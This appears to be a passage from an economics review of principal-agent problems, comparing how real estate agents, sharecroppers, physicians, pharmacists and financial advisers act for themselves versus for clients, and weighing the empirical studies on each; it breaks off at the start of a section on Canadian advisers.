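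Researchers can vary the relationship between agent and client by studying sales by agents' relatives. Lopez (2019), in *Asymmetric Information and Personal Affiliations in Brokered Housing Transactions*, found that sellers with a real estate licence got about 1.6 percent, or $3,200, more for their properties. Unlicensed sellers with a licensed spouse, sibling or parent got about the same premium, so a house can sell at a premium even when the licensee doesn't own it.

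The result is compatible with both an information effect and an incentive effect. A brother may do well because his sister tells him frankly which offers are good. He may also do well because she works as hard for him as for herself, and a spouse may share the proceeds outright. Lopez also found that training in appraisal went with larger price differences and informative public records with smaller ones, which suggests that knowledge matters. It would help to know how relatives fare when an unrelated agent handles the sale. A premium in those cases could not come from the licensed relative's own effort in selling the house, though it could still reflect her advice on what to repair. (Doctors' relatives provide similar evidence, discussed in a later section.)

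Rentals allow a comparison under a different kind of fee. Lopez (2022), in *Is there a Principal-Agency Problem with Real Estate Agents in Rental Markets?*, examined more than 270,000 leases in Las Vegas, where landlords commonly pay a flat commission of around $600. Agents got 0.7 percent more rent for their own properties, or about $9 a month, and 1.1 percent more for properties belonging to relatives or others with a personal connection to a licensee. The two premiums were not statistically different, and Lopez infers from this that agents probably work as hard for family as for themselves.

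The gap between agents' own properties and their clients' is smaller for rentals than for sales, even though an agent on a flat fee earns nothing extra from a higher rent. Converting the extra rent into property value gives about $1,165, less than half the $3,200 premium on sales in the same area. Lopez suggests this is because landlords can judge an agent's work more easily, finding a tenant takes little effort, and agents want repeat business. The size of an agent's share is therefore a poor guide to the client's loss unless one also knows how easily the client can check the agent's work.

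*Examining Both Sides of the Transaction* (Hayunga and Munneke, 2021) extended the comparison to houses that agents buy for themselves. Lopez puts the agents' discount in such studies at 1 to 4 percent. An agent cannot have improved a house before she bought it, so her own renovations don't explain the discount. But she may choose houses in worse condition than the records suggest. If she then repairs them before selling, unrecorded condition could create both a discount when she buys and a premium when she sells.

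A change in market rules can reveal a conflict of interest without data on agents' own houses. In *Aging and Housing Returns*, Amornsiripanitch, Strahan and Zhang (2025) found that sellers over 75 earned lower returns on their homes than younger sellers. Older sellers were also more likely to use private listings, which fewer buyers see and which can let an agent collect fees from both sides. After the listing service in Illinois made private listings more transparent, the shortfall in older sellers' returns fell from 0.83 to 0.40 percentage points a year. Comparing returns before and after the change avoids having to match agents' houses with clients', but it does not estimate the self-client gap.

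### The same farmer on two kinds of land

Farming provides a closer comparison than housing because one farmer can work both rented land and his own in the same season. A sharecropper gives the landlord part of the harvest, often half, as rent. He is the agent on the rented land, with the landlord as his client, but he keeps the whole harvest from land he owns. If he gives up half, an extra day of weeding must add twice as much to the crop on rented land as on his own to be worth his effort.

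Comparing sharecroppers with landowners would not isolate this effect, since landowners may be richer, more skilled or better equipped. Radwan Shaban (1987), in *Testing between Competing Models of Sharecropping*, avoided the problem by studying households in eight Indian villages that farmed both their own land and sharecropped land. For each household, he compared the two kinds of plot. If *a* stands for everything about a household that affects all its plots equally, such as skill, then

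*y*(own) − *y*(shared) = (*a* + *b* + *q*(own)) − (*a* + *q*(shared)) = *b* + *q*(own) − *q*(shared)

where *y* is output per acre, *b* is the effect of keeping the whole crop and *q* is the quality of the plot. The household's skill cancels out, even though nobody measured it. The quality of the land does not.

Households produced about 33 percent more output per acre on the plots they owned, and used between 19 and 55 percent more of the main inputs, such as labour. But these plots were also better irrigated. After Shaban adjusted for irrigation, soil and plot value, the difference in output was about 16 percent. Differences between the plots therefore accounted for about half of the original gap, even though the same farmers worked both kinds of plot.

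Levitt and Syverson's comparison of each agent with herself has the same limitation. But Shaban's adjustment is probably more complete, because plots of land are simpler than houses and a researcher can record soil and water more easily than tasteful tiling. A landlord might still rent out his worst land for reasons that no survey records.

The gap is much larger for farm plots than for house sales, even though a sharecropper typically keeps half of any extra output and a real estate agent keeps only about 1.5 percent of any extra price. A likely reason is that a harvest depends heavily on the farmer's work, while a house's price depends mostly on the house and its location. An agent who makes little effort will usually still sell a house for close to its full value.

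Shaban could also compare the plots farmers owned with plots they rented for a fixed payment, a comparison that studies of house sales lack. Farmers who paid a fixed rent kept all of any extra output, as owners did. He found no systematic difference between the two kinds of plot. This suggests that output was lower on sharecropped land because the harvest was shared, and not because the farmer was working someone else's land. The equivalent in housing would be an agent who sells a client's house, pays the client a fixed sum and keeps the rest of the price.

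## Physicians as patients: testing whether doctors induce demand

Unlike a farmer, who can work his own land, a surgeon who needs an operation must become another doctor's client. Studies of physicians' own care therefore mostly compare physicians with other patients. The treating doctor has the same incentive with both, but a physician is more likely to recognise an operation she doesn't need. If patients without medical training have a profitable operation more often than similar physicians do, the excess may be supplier-induced demand, which is care that a fully informed client would refuse.

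Economists usually credit the idea of induced demand to *Supplier-Induced Demand* (Evans 1974). *Physician-Induced Demand* (Johnson 2014) uses Thomas McGuire's narrower definition, in which the doctor influences demand "against the physician's interpretation of the best interests of the patient". Under that definition, a doctor who sincerely overrates the operations he performs does not induce demand, although a fully informed patient might refuse them. Comparing patients cannot distinguish this doctor from one who knowingly recommends operations against the patient's interests, because it does not show what doctors believed.

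*What Is Unnecessary Surgery* describes the fully informed consumer as an artificial person who combines the physician's knowledge of costs and consequences with the patient's own preferences and income. This is close to the benchmark for residual loss set out earlier. A physician-patient only approximates that benchmark, because she has her own preferences and income rather than those of an ordinary patient.

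Some researchers have instead tested for induced demand by checking whether places with more doctors have more treatment. One such study, which Johnson reviews, found that 10 percent more surgeons was associated with 3 percent more surgery. But when David Dranove and Paul Wehner applied a similar method to obstetricians, more obstetricians appeared to cause more births, which suggests that the method was measuring something other than induced demand.

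Other researchers have studied how doctors respond to changes in their fees or incomes. Doctors do respond, but this does not prove that they persuade patients to accept more care, since a doctor can favour well-paid services even when patients fully understand those services. But such a doctor would have no reason to treat informed and uninformed patients differently, so a difference in treatment between the two groups is more direct evidence of induced demand, provided that the groups are otherwise alike.

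### Three surveys that disagree

John Bunker and Byron Brown published the first comparison of this kind in 1974. They asked physicians, lawyers, Protestant ministers and businessmen in Santa Clara and some other California counties about all their past operations, and estimated national rates from hospital discharge records for comparison. The physicians and the other professionals had 25 to 30 percent more surgery than the country as a whole. Physicians' families had at least as much surgery as the other professionals' families. Bunker and Brown concluded that a better-informed public would want more surgery.

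Hay and Leahy (1982), in *Physician-induced demand*, used survey data to control for income, insurance and self-reported health, since doctors might use more care because they have more money or better insurance. According to Johnson, they still found that physicians used more care.

A Swiss survey then found the opposite. Domenighetti, Casabianca and colleagues (1993), in *Revisiting the Most Informed Consumer of Surgical Services*, sent anonymous questionnaires to physicians, lawyers and a sample of the general population, mostly in the canton of Ticino. Response rates in the three groups ranged from 82 to 95 percent. The table gives the percentage who had ever had each operation, adjusted for age and sex. The tonsil and appendix figures cover the respondents' sons and daughters, and the lawyers' figures for the two gynaecological operations cover their wives.

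| Operation | Physicians | Lawyers | General population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonsil removal | 21.9 | 24.6 | 32.0 |
| Appendix removal | 13.3 | 12.3 | 12.2 |
| Scraping of the womb lining | 33.7 | 35.8 | 40.1 |
| Hysterectomy | 10.0 | 8.5 | 15.7 |
| Hernia repair | 4.5 | 5.1 | 6.9 |
| Haemorrhoid removal | 2.4 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Gallbladder removal | 2.7 | 2.8 | 5.0 |

Across the seven operations, the general population had 32.7 percent more surgery than the physicians' group. Only appendix removal showed no significant difference, which Domenighetti and colleagues think is because doctors largely agree on when it is necessary. This result also suggests that the other differences did not arise because physicians forgot to report operations, since they would presumably have forgotten appendix removals too.

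The lawyers' low rate is harder to explain. They had no medical training, yet they had only 5 percent more surgery than physicians, a difference that could easily be chance. Social class doesn't seem to be the reason, because other professionals and managers had about 25 percent more. Domenighetti and colleagues suggest that doctors are more careful about operating on people who know how to sue. If so, part of the physicians' low rate may also come from the treating doctor's caution rather than the patient's knowledge.

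Domenighetti and colleagues attribute the conflict with the Californian survey mainly to money. Almost everyone in Switzerland had insurance that covered surgery, while many Americans could not afford it, which would have lowered the US average. This explains well why Californian professionals had more surgery than the rest of the country, but not why physicians had as much surgery as the lawyers and businessmen who lived near them, or why Hay and Leahy found higher use after controlling for insurance.

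None of the three surveys could establish how much surgery each group needed. In the Swiss data, for example, the whole difference in gallbladder operations came from women: 6.5 percent of women in the general population had had one, compared with 2.0 percent of female physicians. Doctors may have talked many patients into surgery, but the female physicians may also have had fewer gallstones.

### Caesareans in California and Texas

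Childbirth reduces this problem because everyone in the comparison has the same basic need for care, and birth records list many of the risks. Johnson and Rehavi matched California birth records for 1996 to 2005 with the state's database of licensed physicians. They kept only births of single babies to families in which at least one parent had a college degree, and only first births, because the first delivery affects how doctors handle later ones. This left 582,528 births, including 3,286 to physicians. They also used Texas records that included 2,619 births to physicians.

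Under fee-for-service payment, in which doctors earn a separate fee for each service, an American obstetrician typically earned about $380 to $500 more for a caesarean than for a vaginal birth. The operation also takes less time on average. It is sometimes clearly necessary, but in many slow labours the guidelines leave the decision to the obstetrician, and a woman in labour has little chance to get a second opinion.

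In California, outside a group of hospitals discussed below, physicians' caesarean rate was 2.1 percentage points (about 7 percent) lower than that of comparable mothers. All of the difference came from caesareans that obstetricians decided on after labour had begun, which were 11 percent less common among physicians. Physicians were just as likely as other mothers to schedule a caesarean in advance, so a general dislike of surgery is an unlikely explanation. In Texas, the overall difference was 2.8 points (8.5 percent). Johnson and Rehavi summarise these results as a reduction of about 10 percent.

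Physicians might have fewer C-sections because they choose hospitals that perform fewer of them. When Johnson and Rehavi compared mothers within the same hospital, the gap shrank by about a quarter in Texas and a fifth in California. The Texas records for 2005 to 2007 also name the obstetrician. Among patients of the same obstetrician, physicians' rate was still 2.5 percentage points lower, compared with 3.1 points before this adjustment, though the estimate is less certain because it is based on fewer births. Most of the gap therefore seems to arise because the same doctors treat physicians differently from other patients.

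In the Texan data, physician mothers who worked in surgery, anaesthesia or a field that cares for mothers and babies had a caesarean rate about 4 percentage points below that of non-physicians. For physicians in less relevant specialties, such as geriatrics, the difference was only about 1 point. This pattern would be expected if patients are protected by knowledge of childbirth rather than by their status as doctors.

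The results for physicians' wives and partners fit the theory less well. When the father worked in a relevant specialty, the mother's surgery rate was about 2 points lower than in families without a physician. But when he worked in another field, it was about 2 points higher, and the theory doesn't explain why a little medical knowledge should lead to more surgery.

### What happens when the incentive is reversed

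About 15 percent of Californian births took place in hospitals owned by a health maintenance organisation (HMO), an insurer that provides care itself. The HMO bore the cost of caesareans and paid 95 percent of its physicians a salary, and its medical groups could earn extra by keeping costs under budget. Obstetricians there therefore had a reason to do fewer caesareans, whereas most of those elsewhere had a reason to do more.

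Johnson and Rehavi model what should happen in each setting. Suppose each patient has a number, *z*, that measures her need for a caesarean, and the operation is medically right when *z* is at least *z\**. The obstetrician can see *z*, but he doesn't know whether the patient can. An uninformed patient accepts his advice, while an informed patient accepts only the right treatment and is more annoyed by bad advice the further it is from what she needs.

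Let *π* be the obstetrician's extra profit from a caesarean and *p* the probability that the patient is informed. Recommending the operation gains him *π* if she is uninformed, which has probability 1 − *p*. If she is informed, it changes her satisfaction by 2(*z* − *z\**) compared with recommending a vaginal birth, since one piece of advice pleases her as much as the other displeases her. He therefore recommends a caesarean whenever

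(1 − *p*)*π* + 2*p*(*z* − *z\**) ≥ 0, or *z* ≥ *z\** − (1 − *p*)*π* / 2*p*

This is the simplest case, in which annoyance rises linearly. The distortion is half the profit multiplied by the odds that the patient is uninformed, so as patients know less, it grows faster than the earlier, rougher formula implies.

In an invented example, *z\** is 50 and *π* is worth 10 points on the same scale. If the patient has a 90 percent chance of being informed, the obstetrician operates from 49.4 upward, which is almost right. If the chance is only 20 percent, he operates from 30 upward and performs many needless caesareans. When *π* is minus 10, as it might be in an HMO's hospital, he operates on the patient with the 20 percent chance only from 70 upward, and some women who need the operation don't get it. The threshold for the patient with the 90 percent chance rises only to 50.6, so the change in incentives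 barely affects her.

The Californian births followed this pattern. The last column compares rates in the HMO's hospitals with rates elsewhere, adjusted for the mothers' characteristics.

| Mothers | Caesarean rate elsewhere | Caesarean rate in HMO-owned hospitals | Adjusted difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 27.4% | 31.0% | +0.6 |
| Others | 29.1% | 26.1% | −4.9 |

Physicians had fewer caesareans than other mothers where the operation was profitable and more where it was costly to the provider. The gap moved by 5.5 points between the two settings. This change is better evidence of an agency problem than the 2-point gap outside the HMO's hospitals. If physicians had fewer caesareans because they were healthier, braver or in a hurry to get back to work, they should have had fewer in both settings. A critic would have to find a difference between physicians and other mothers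 that changes direction with the way the hospital pays its doctors.

The estimate is much less precise than the main result, however, because only 520 physicians gave birth in the HMO's hospitals. With a standard error of 2.3 points, the interaction could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 points. The data also do not rule out an effect of payment on physicians, whose rate could have been about 4 points lower in the HMO's hospitals than elsewhere, which would be most of the effect on other mothers.

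About half of the interaction came from scheduled caesareans, even though physicians and other mothers had these at similar rates outside the HMO. Guidelines for scheduled operations are clearer and the patient has weeks to think, so one would not expect uninformed patients to lose most here. Physicians who chose the HMO may also have differed from those who didn't. Johnson and Rehavi found the same general pattern when they compared mothers within the same postal area and when they included only women who used their nearest hospital. These results make selection less likely but don't rule it out.

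### Better care, or favours for colleagues?

Outside the HMO's hospitals, physicians had fewer caesareans than other mothers, and they and their babies also did better. In the whole sample there, 8.9 percent of mothers had a serious tear and 4.5 percent had an infection, and physicians' rates were about 1.2 percentage points lower for each. Their babies had somewhat fewer injuries and needed a breathing tube less often. Non-physicians in the HMO's hospitals had fewer caesareans than non-physicians elsewhere, but more tears and severe bleeding. Physicians in the HMO's hospitals had most of the same increase in tears but not the increase in bleeding.

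Serious tears result from vaginal births, and physicians had more vaginal births, so one would expect them to have more tears. Their lower rate is slightly awkward for Johnson and Rehavi because it suggests that physicians were healthier in some unrecorded way or received more careful attention during the birth.

Johnson and Rehavi answer the objection that obstetricians favour fellow doctors by noting that physicians' hospital charges were 2.6 percent lower than other patients' in the same hospitals, so any favour must have been unbilled attention. They also found similar results when they left out teaching hospitals, where senior doctors might have stepped in for a colleague. Favouritism also doesn't easily explain why a physician-mother's specialty matters so much.

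But the comparison with the HMO cannot rule out the possibility that doctors treat colleagues better out of courtesy. If doctors ignore money when they treat colleagues, physicians will get the medically best treatment in every hospital, just as they would if they used their own knowledge to protect themselves. Other patients would still lose something to their doctors' incentives. But the remedy depends on which explanation is right, because teaching patients about caesareans would help if knowledge protects physicians, but it wouldn't get patients the courtesy that doctors show colleagues.

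A treating doctor may also fear a knowledgeable patient. In the model, this fear is part of how information works. The obstetrician expects a physician to notice bad advice and so avoids giving it, even if the physician never objects to anything. Fear of a lawsuit would be a separate explanation. Obstetricians might do fewer defensive caesareans on physicians if they thought physicians were less likely to sue, but the gap between physicians and other patients was at least as large in Texas, where the law was more favorable to obstetricians, as in California. The evidence on Swiss lawyers suggests that legal fear can also reduce surgery, so the direction of its effect isn't obvious in advance.

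Physicians and other mothers may still differ in health, although the recorded differences do not all favour physicians. Physicians were about a year and a half older and more often had babies who grew too slowly, but they had fewer very large babies. Johnson and Rehavi controlled for these and many other risks. They left out diagnoses such as "failure to progress", because an obstetrician who wants to operate can record one to justify surgery. Adjusting for such a diagnosis could hide the behaviour they were trying to measure.

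The higher cost of time away from work does not appear to explain why physicians have fewer caesareans. Self-employed women, who face a similar cost, had about the same rate as other educated women. Physicians were also more likely to have their labour induced and to have an epidural, so they were not avoiding medical intervention in general.

Obstetricians have only a small financial incentive to perform extra caesareans. If they perform 2 more for every 100 patients and earn $369 more for each, as Medicare's average fees imply, they earn about $7 more per patient. Hospital charges averaged $19,124 per birth and were 2.6 percent, or about $490, lower for mothers who were physicians. The method of delivery accounts for over a third of that difference. Charges overstate what insurers pay, and insurers rather than patients cover much of the bill. But the mother bears the surgery and the longer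 recovery, so her loss can be far larger than the doctor's gain.

### Military physicians and routine care

If knowledge protects patients so well, physicians should receive much better care in other areas of medicine too. *Is Great Information Good Enough* (Frakes, Gruber and Jena, 2019 working paper, published in the *Journal of Health Economics* in 2021) tested this with records from the US Military Health System. It compared physicians on active duty with other military officers, who had similar pay and the same insurance and paid nothing for their care.

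They chose treatments for which guidelines set a clear standard. Some were low-value care, such as a chest X-ray before a cataract operation, which almost no patient needs. Others were high-value care, such as cholesterol-lowering statins for patients with heart disease. Including both kinds helps separate the effect of medical knowledge from differences in preferences or health. A physician who disliked treatment, or was healthier than her records showed, would have less of both kinds, while one who used her knowledge would have less low-value care and more high-value care.

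| Care | Other officers and physicians together | Estimated difference for physicians, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Any caesarean | 31.0% | −1.7 |
| Caesarean in a lower-risk birth | 18.4% | −2.9 |
| Chest X-ray before minor surgery | 9.6% | −2.2 |
| Any needless test before minor surgery | 35.1% | −0.5 |
| Complete yearly diabetes care | 57.8% | +0.6 |
| Statins for at least 80% of the year | 46.7% | −1.7 |

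Only the second and third differences are statistically clear. Physicians had far fewer needless X-rays, but about a third of them still had some needless test before minor surgery. Physicians with heart disease were no more likely than other officers to keep taking their statins. Those newly diagnosed with high blood pressure had medicine for 1.9 percentage points more of the year, a real but small improvement. For most kinds of low-value care, Frakes and colleagues found that physicians closed less than a fifth of the gap between ordinary practice and the guideline.

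The estimates for caesareans agree quite well with those from California and Texas. The studies differ partly in their benchmarks. Johnson and Rehavi compare physicians with other patients, while Frakes and colleagues also compare them with an ideal, which for caesareans is the World Health Organization's recommended rate of 10 to 15 percent. The Californian reduction of 2.1 percentage points is 7 percent of the ordinary rate of 29.1 percent, and it closes only about 15 percent of the gap between that rate and the top of the recommended range. The same result can therefore be evidence of induced demand and also show that inducement by individual doctors explains little of the overuse.

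The kinds of care also differ. A caesarean is a major operation that a conscious patient has strong reasons to avoid if she can. A blood test before minor surgery is free for a military patient and takes little time, so few people would object to it even if they knew it was pointless. Taking a statin every day depends largely on the patient's own habits. If a cardiologist forgets her pills, the cause is not a conflict of interest, so comparisons of this sort of high-value care measure the effect of knowledge and provide little evidence about agency costs.

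*Re-Examining Supplier-Induced Demand in Health Care* (Si, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) found a similar contrast in China between patients with and without a connection to a health professional. The connected patients used about as much care as the others but had lower spending per outpatient visit. This makes sense if patients largely decide whether to see a doctor, while the doctor decides what to do and what to charge once they arrive. But the comparison of outpatient spending included only 32 connected patients, too few to support a firm conclusion.

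Payment could also explain why physician patients gained so little in the military system. Doctors on military bases are salaried and earn nothing extra from an operation or a test, so they have less reason to induce demand that a knowledgeable patient would resist. Frakes and colleagues could examine this because some patients used civilian doctors off the base, who more often earned a fee for each service. If physician patients are resisting induced demand, their advantage over other patients should be larger off the base.

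Military physicians' caesarean rate was about 3 percentage points lower than other officers' in base hospitals and about 2 points higher in civilian hospitals, the opposite of what the Californian results suggest. At least three-quarters of the physicians' births were in base hospitals, so the estimate for civilian hospitals is imprecise, and the difference between the two settings was only marginally significant. Physicians who used civilian hospitals also tended to live further from a base and may have differed in other ways. Even so, the military data don't support the interaction on which Johnson and Rehavi's case for induced demand largely depends. Physicians had somewhat fewer caesareans in both sets of records, but the evidence that payment is the reason still comes mainly from the 520 physicians who gave birth in one Californian HMO's hospitals.

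## Measuring what expert knowledge alone changes: pharmacists, chefs and doctors' relatives

A physician who becomes a patient still depends on a doctor who has incentives. A pharmacist buying aspirin for herself has no agent, so comparing her choices with other shoppers' helps researchers interpret gaps that also reflect agents' incentives. If knowledge alone can change choices a lot, researchers cannot attribute the whole difference between professionals' and clients' choices to disloyal agents.

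### Pharmacists' painkillers and chefs' sugar

Bronnenberg and colleagues used the Nielsen Homescan panel, whose members scan the barcodes of the packaged goods they buy. The data cover 125,114 American households and more than 77 million shopping trips from 2004 to 2011. To identify experts, they surveyed panel members about their current or most recent occupation, then classified each household by the occupation of its main shopper. They also asked respondents to pick the active ingredients of five headache brands from a list. The average respondent got 59 percent right, and pharmacists got 89 percent.

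National brands made up 26 percent of the headache pills that the average household bought, but only 9 percent of those that pharmacists' households bought. Even 9 percent probably overstates pharmacists' preference for national brands, because a spouse sometimes does the shopping and shop brands sometimes run out. Among pharmacists who lived alone, the share was 5 percent, though the sample included only 22 of them.

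Richer people buy more national brands, so the comparison has to allow for income. After adjusting for income, other household characteristics, and where and when people shopped, Bronnenberg and colleagues found that pharmacists and physicians were 15 percentage points more likely than people outside health care to buy the shop brand. Nurses and other health workers were 8 points more likely.

Staff discounts and free samples don't seem to explain this, since the difference was still 14 points among shoppers who were not in paid work. The difference shrank to 3 points, and was no longer statistically significant, among shoppers who knew all five ingredients and firmly believed that shop brands were just as safe. Well-informed amateurs therefore shop much as pharmacists do. This test may slightly overstate the effect of knowledge, because people who like saving money may be more likely both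 to read ingredient lists and to trust cheap brands.

Chefs bought shop brands for 77 percent of their salt, sugar and baking soda, compared with 60 percent for the average household, and the difference was 12 points after adjustment. But chefs were also 11 points more likely to buy shop-brand headache remedies, which knowledge of food does not obviously explain. Bronnenberg and colleagues suggest that some of their expertise may carry over, but chefs may also just care less about brands. Pharmacists and physicians showed no such tendency when buying salt and sugar, so their result is easier to attribute to knowledge.

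The pattern was weaker for other products. Pharmacists and physicians favoured shop brands in 34 of 50 health categories, and on average were about a quarter less likely than other shoppers to buy the national brand. Chefs favoured shop brands in 148 of 241 food and drink categories and national brands in the other 93, and on average were only 2 percent less likely than other shoppers to buy the national brand. Experts may notice real differences between brands of cola that don't exist between brands of sugar.

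### What ignorance costs a shopper

To turn these purchases into a loss, Bronnenberg and colleagues have to estimate how much of a brand's supposed value is real. In their model, a shopper believes the national brand is worth *v* dollars more to him than the shop brand. It costs *d* dollars more, and its true extra value to him is *kv*. If he learns the truth and switches to the shop brand, he gains

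*d* − *kv*

If *k* is 1, the brand is worth as much extra as the shopper thought, and if *k* is 0, the products are identical and he saves the whole price difference by switching. Bronnenberg and colleagues choose *k* for each product so that the model matches how much more often experts buy the shop brand. Their average figures for headache remedies imply a *k* of roughly 0.5. A shopper who pays $4 extra for a brand he thinks is worth $5 more would then get $2.50 of real benefit from it, and would gain $1.50 by switching.

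This is why the estimated benefit is much smaller than the savings. If everyone were as informed as a pharmacist or physician and prices stayed the same, the national brands' share of headache remedies would fall from 26 to 12 percent and spending would fall by 14 percent. Shoppers would gain only about 4 percent of current spending, or $110 million a year. If the manufacturers then cut their prices, the gain would rise to 15 percent and the national brands would regain their lost share. The 15 percent estimate depends on strong assumptions about how firms compete, and its standard error is 6 points. Across all the health and food products in the study, the average household would gain $7.92 a year at current prices.

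The model also assumes that knowledge doesn't change how well a pill works. If faith in Bayer relieves someone's headache, telling him that the shop brand is equivalent could make him worse off.

Pharmacists may differ from other shoppers in more than knowledge, a problem that an experiment can avoid. In *Information Distortion in Label Design in the Over-the-Counter Drug Market*, Evdokimova randomly assigned people to see ordinary or more informative drug labels. They looked at three products at a time and chose the two they thought most alike in relieving pain. With ordinary labels, 42 percent of answers wrongly paired two different drugs that were both labelled for, say, migraine, instead of two identical drugs with different labels. Evdokimova then used people's beliefs in a model of real sales and estimated that a clear statement of equivalence would reduce spending by 12 percent. This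 figure comes from a simulation, because nobody bought anything with the new labels. Like Bronnenberg and colleagues, she found that mistaken beliefs explain only part of the demand for expensive brands, because some people simply prefer them.

### From the pharmacist's own basket to her advice

Bronnenberg and colleagues never observed a pharmacist choosing or recommending anything for a customer. Their result is therefore not an agency cost, and it would be a mistake to read the difference between 9 and 26 percent as a sign that pharmacists mislead people. Many shoppers never ask for advice. To measure an agency cost, a researcher would also need to know:

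- what pharmacists recommend to customers with the same symptoms, in shops that stock both products;
- what those customers need and like, such as a tablet that is easy to swallow;
- what customers buy after hearing the advice, and at what price;
- what the pharmacy earns on each product, and how much of that reaches the pharmacist.

Suppose pharmacists buy the national brand for themselves 9 percent of the time but recommend it to 29 percent of similar customers (the 29 percent is invented). At the $4.30 price difference for Bayer aspirin, the 20 extra recommendations per 100 customers would cost up to $86 in total, or 86 cents per customer. The loss is smaller if some customers ignore the advice or benefit from the brand. To show that incentives caused the extra recommendations, a researcher would have to compare the advice of pharmacies that earn different margins on the same two products.

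The incentive may even favour the customer. In Bronnenberg and colleagues' simplified model, the retailer keeps the profit on its own brand and the manufacturer keeps the profit on the national brand, so a pharmacy chain would want its staff to recommend the cheaper store brand. A pharmacist might then give customers excellent advice because it benefits her employer. Finding no self-client gap in that case would be poor evidence of how she behaves when the expensive product is more profitable to sell.

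A planned Canadian experiment would come close to supplying the missing recommendations. Ammi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Advice*, planned to send undercover shoppers twice to each of 100 pharmacies in Ottawa. On one visit, the shopper asks what to give a sister with a toothache. On the other, the shopper holds out Advil and generic ibuprofen and asks which is better for her. The registration, from August 2026, includes no results. The experiment mainly tests how the wording of the question affects the advice, but the answers will also show how often pharmacists recommend the brand. Comparing that advice with the pharmacists' choices for themselves would still require data on their own purchases.

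Surveys offer weaker evidence. Pharmacy Times' *Do Pharmacists Prefer Generics or Branded Drugs for Self Treating Health Problems* reports that pharmacists in one American state preferred generics for treating themselves across nine symptoms. This agrees with the purchase data, but the survey didn't cover their advice to customers. AARP (2015) describes a survey of pharmacists' recommendations, but it covered only brand-name products, so it can't show whether they recommend generics over brands.

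Doctors' advice sometimes departs from their own beliefs. According to Pharmacy Times' *GIs Say OTC Generics Effective but Still Recommend Brand Name Laxatives*, 76 percent of surveyed gastroenterologists thought that shop-brand acid reducers worked as well as national brands, yet half of those surveyed recommended brand-name products to patients more than 30 percent of the time. Fewer than a third knew how much money the shop brands would save, so these recommendations don't necessarily reflect a conflict of interest. Doctors who don't know the price difference have little reason to mention the cheaper product, even if they gain nothing from the expensive one.

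### Doctors' relatives in Sweden

Doctors' relatives can get expert advice without having trained in medicine, so researchers can study them to separate the effect of access to knowledge from the effects of medical training and the strains of a doctor's job. Unlike people buying aspirin, relatives still depend on a treating doctor, so any difference in their care could also reflect favours or better connections.

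In *A Taste of Their Own Medicine*, Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues (2022) used Swedish records on prescriptions, diagnoses, education and family ties to check whether people followed 63 official medication guidelines. One guideline recommends statins after a heart attack, and another advises pregnant women to avoid certain opioids. The sample included 5.9 million people, of whom about 149,000 were doctors or had a doctor as a partner, parent or child.

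These people followed the guidelines 50.6 percent of the time, compared with 54.4 percent for similar people without a doctor in the close family, although one would expect them to comply more often. Doctors themselves were 8.4 percentage points less likely to comply than people without a doctor in the family, and relatives who were not doctors were 1.8 points less likely. Having a doctor as a relative was thus much more weakly associated with behaviour than being a doctor, whereas relatives of estate agents sold their houses at about the same premium as agents did.

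Income doesn't seem to explain the result, since people with higher-earning relatives in other professions tended to comply more. A preference for taking drugs doesn't seem to explain it either, because compliance was lower both for guidelines that recommend a drug and for guidelines that advise against one. Finkelstein and colleagues suggest that informed patients ignore advice they believe doesn't serve them. The largest difference in compliance, 5.2 points, was for antibiotics, where the guidelines favour narrower drugs partly to protect public health. Among pregnant women, the difference was 2.3 points for drugs to use only when clearly needed and 1.2 points for drugs contraindicated in pregnancy.

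A study cannot safely assume that either the guideline or the expert's choice is right. A doctor who gives her son a broader antibiotic than the guideline recommends may have good clinical reasons, may be putting his interests ahead of everyone else's, or may be overconfident. Finkelstein and colleagues note evidence that patients do worse when practitioners depart from prescribing guidelines, so the experts' choices are not necessarily better.

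### A lottery for becoming a doctor

Families with doctors also differ from other families in wealth, education and habits. Dutch medical schools chose among applicants by a lottery weighted by school grades, which created a natural experiment. In *Do Doctors Improve the Health Care of Their Parents?*, Artmann, Oosterbeek and van der Klaauw (2019) followed the parents of about 22,000 people who first applied between 1988 and 1999, excluding applicants who had a doctor as a parent.

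Losers could apply again, and 42 percent of them eventually became doctors, compared with 81 percent of winners. After adjustments, winning the first lottery raised the chance of becoming a doctor by 36 percentage points. The effect on parents of having a child who is a doctor is therefore the difference in outcomes between winners' and losers' parents, divided by 0.36. If winners' parents had a death rate 1 percentage point lower, this would imply that having a child who is a doctor lowers the rate by about 2.8 points.

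The table shows how much more or less likely doctors' parents were to have died by the end of 2018.

| Comparison | Fathers, in points | Mothers, in points |
|---|---|---|
| With all other parents | −6.6 | −4.3 |
| With parents of other college graduates | −2.7 | −1.4 |
| Lottery estimate | 0.0 | +0.7 |

The large advantage in the first row mostly reflects the kind of family doctors come from. The lottery estimates are close to zero, but with standard errors of 1.5 points for fathers and 1.2 for mothers, they don't rule out benefits as large as those in the second row. Artmann and colleagues also found no clear effect on health care costs, hospital stays or use of medicines. Some lottery losers went into pharmacy or biomedical science, which could have given their parents a little expertise too and made the effect harder to detect. The published version, *Do Doctors Improve the Health Care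 of Their Parents?* (Artmann, Oosterbeek and van der Klaauw, 2022), also concludes that informal access to medical expertise is not an important cause of differences in care and mortality.

A Swedish study by Yiqun Chen, Petra Persson and Maria Polyakova reached the opposite conclusion. According to Artmann and colleagues, its 2019 version used lotteries among medical school applicants with top grades, of whom 188 won and 555 lost. Within eight years, the winners' older relatives had fewer heart attacks and took preventive medicines more reliably, and their younger relatives were more likely to have had the HPV vaccine. Many other estimates were too imprecise to be statistically significant. Chen and colleagues also compared doctors' relatives with lawyers' relatives, and found that mortality was 2 percentage points lower among the doctors' relatives 25 years after the start of medical school.

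Artmann and colleagues dispute the comparison with lawyers. In Dutch data, they found that doctors' fathers had lower mortality than lawyers' fathers from the time their children started university, before the children could have learned much medicine, which suggests that the families already differed. That difference doesn't account for the Swedish lottery results, which included more distant relatives and younger people. But the Dutch lottery involved about 30 times as many applicants and followed the applicants' parents into old age, so it is better evidence on whether having a doctor in the family helps parents live longer.

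## When agents make the same mistakes with their own money: financial advisers

When a doctor ignores a prescribing guideline, it is hard to tell whether she knows better or is overconfident. An investment adviser is easier to judge, because anyone can compare her results with those of a cheap index fund, which holds the shares in a market index without trying to pick winners. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, found that Canadian advisers did about as well with their own money as their clients did, so the self-client gap was close to zero, but both groups did much worse than passive investments with similar risks.

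### The Canadian comparison

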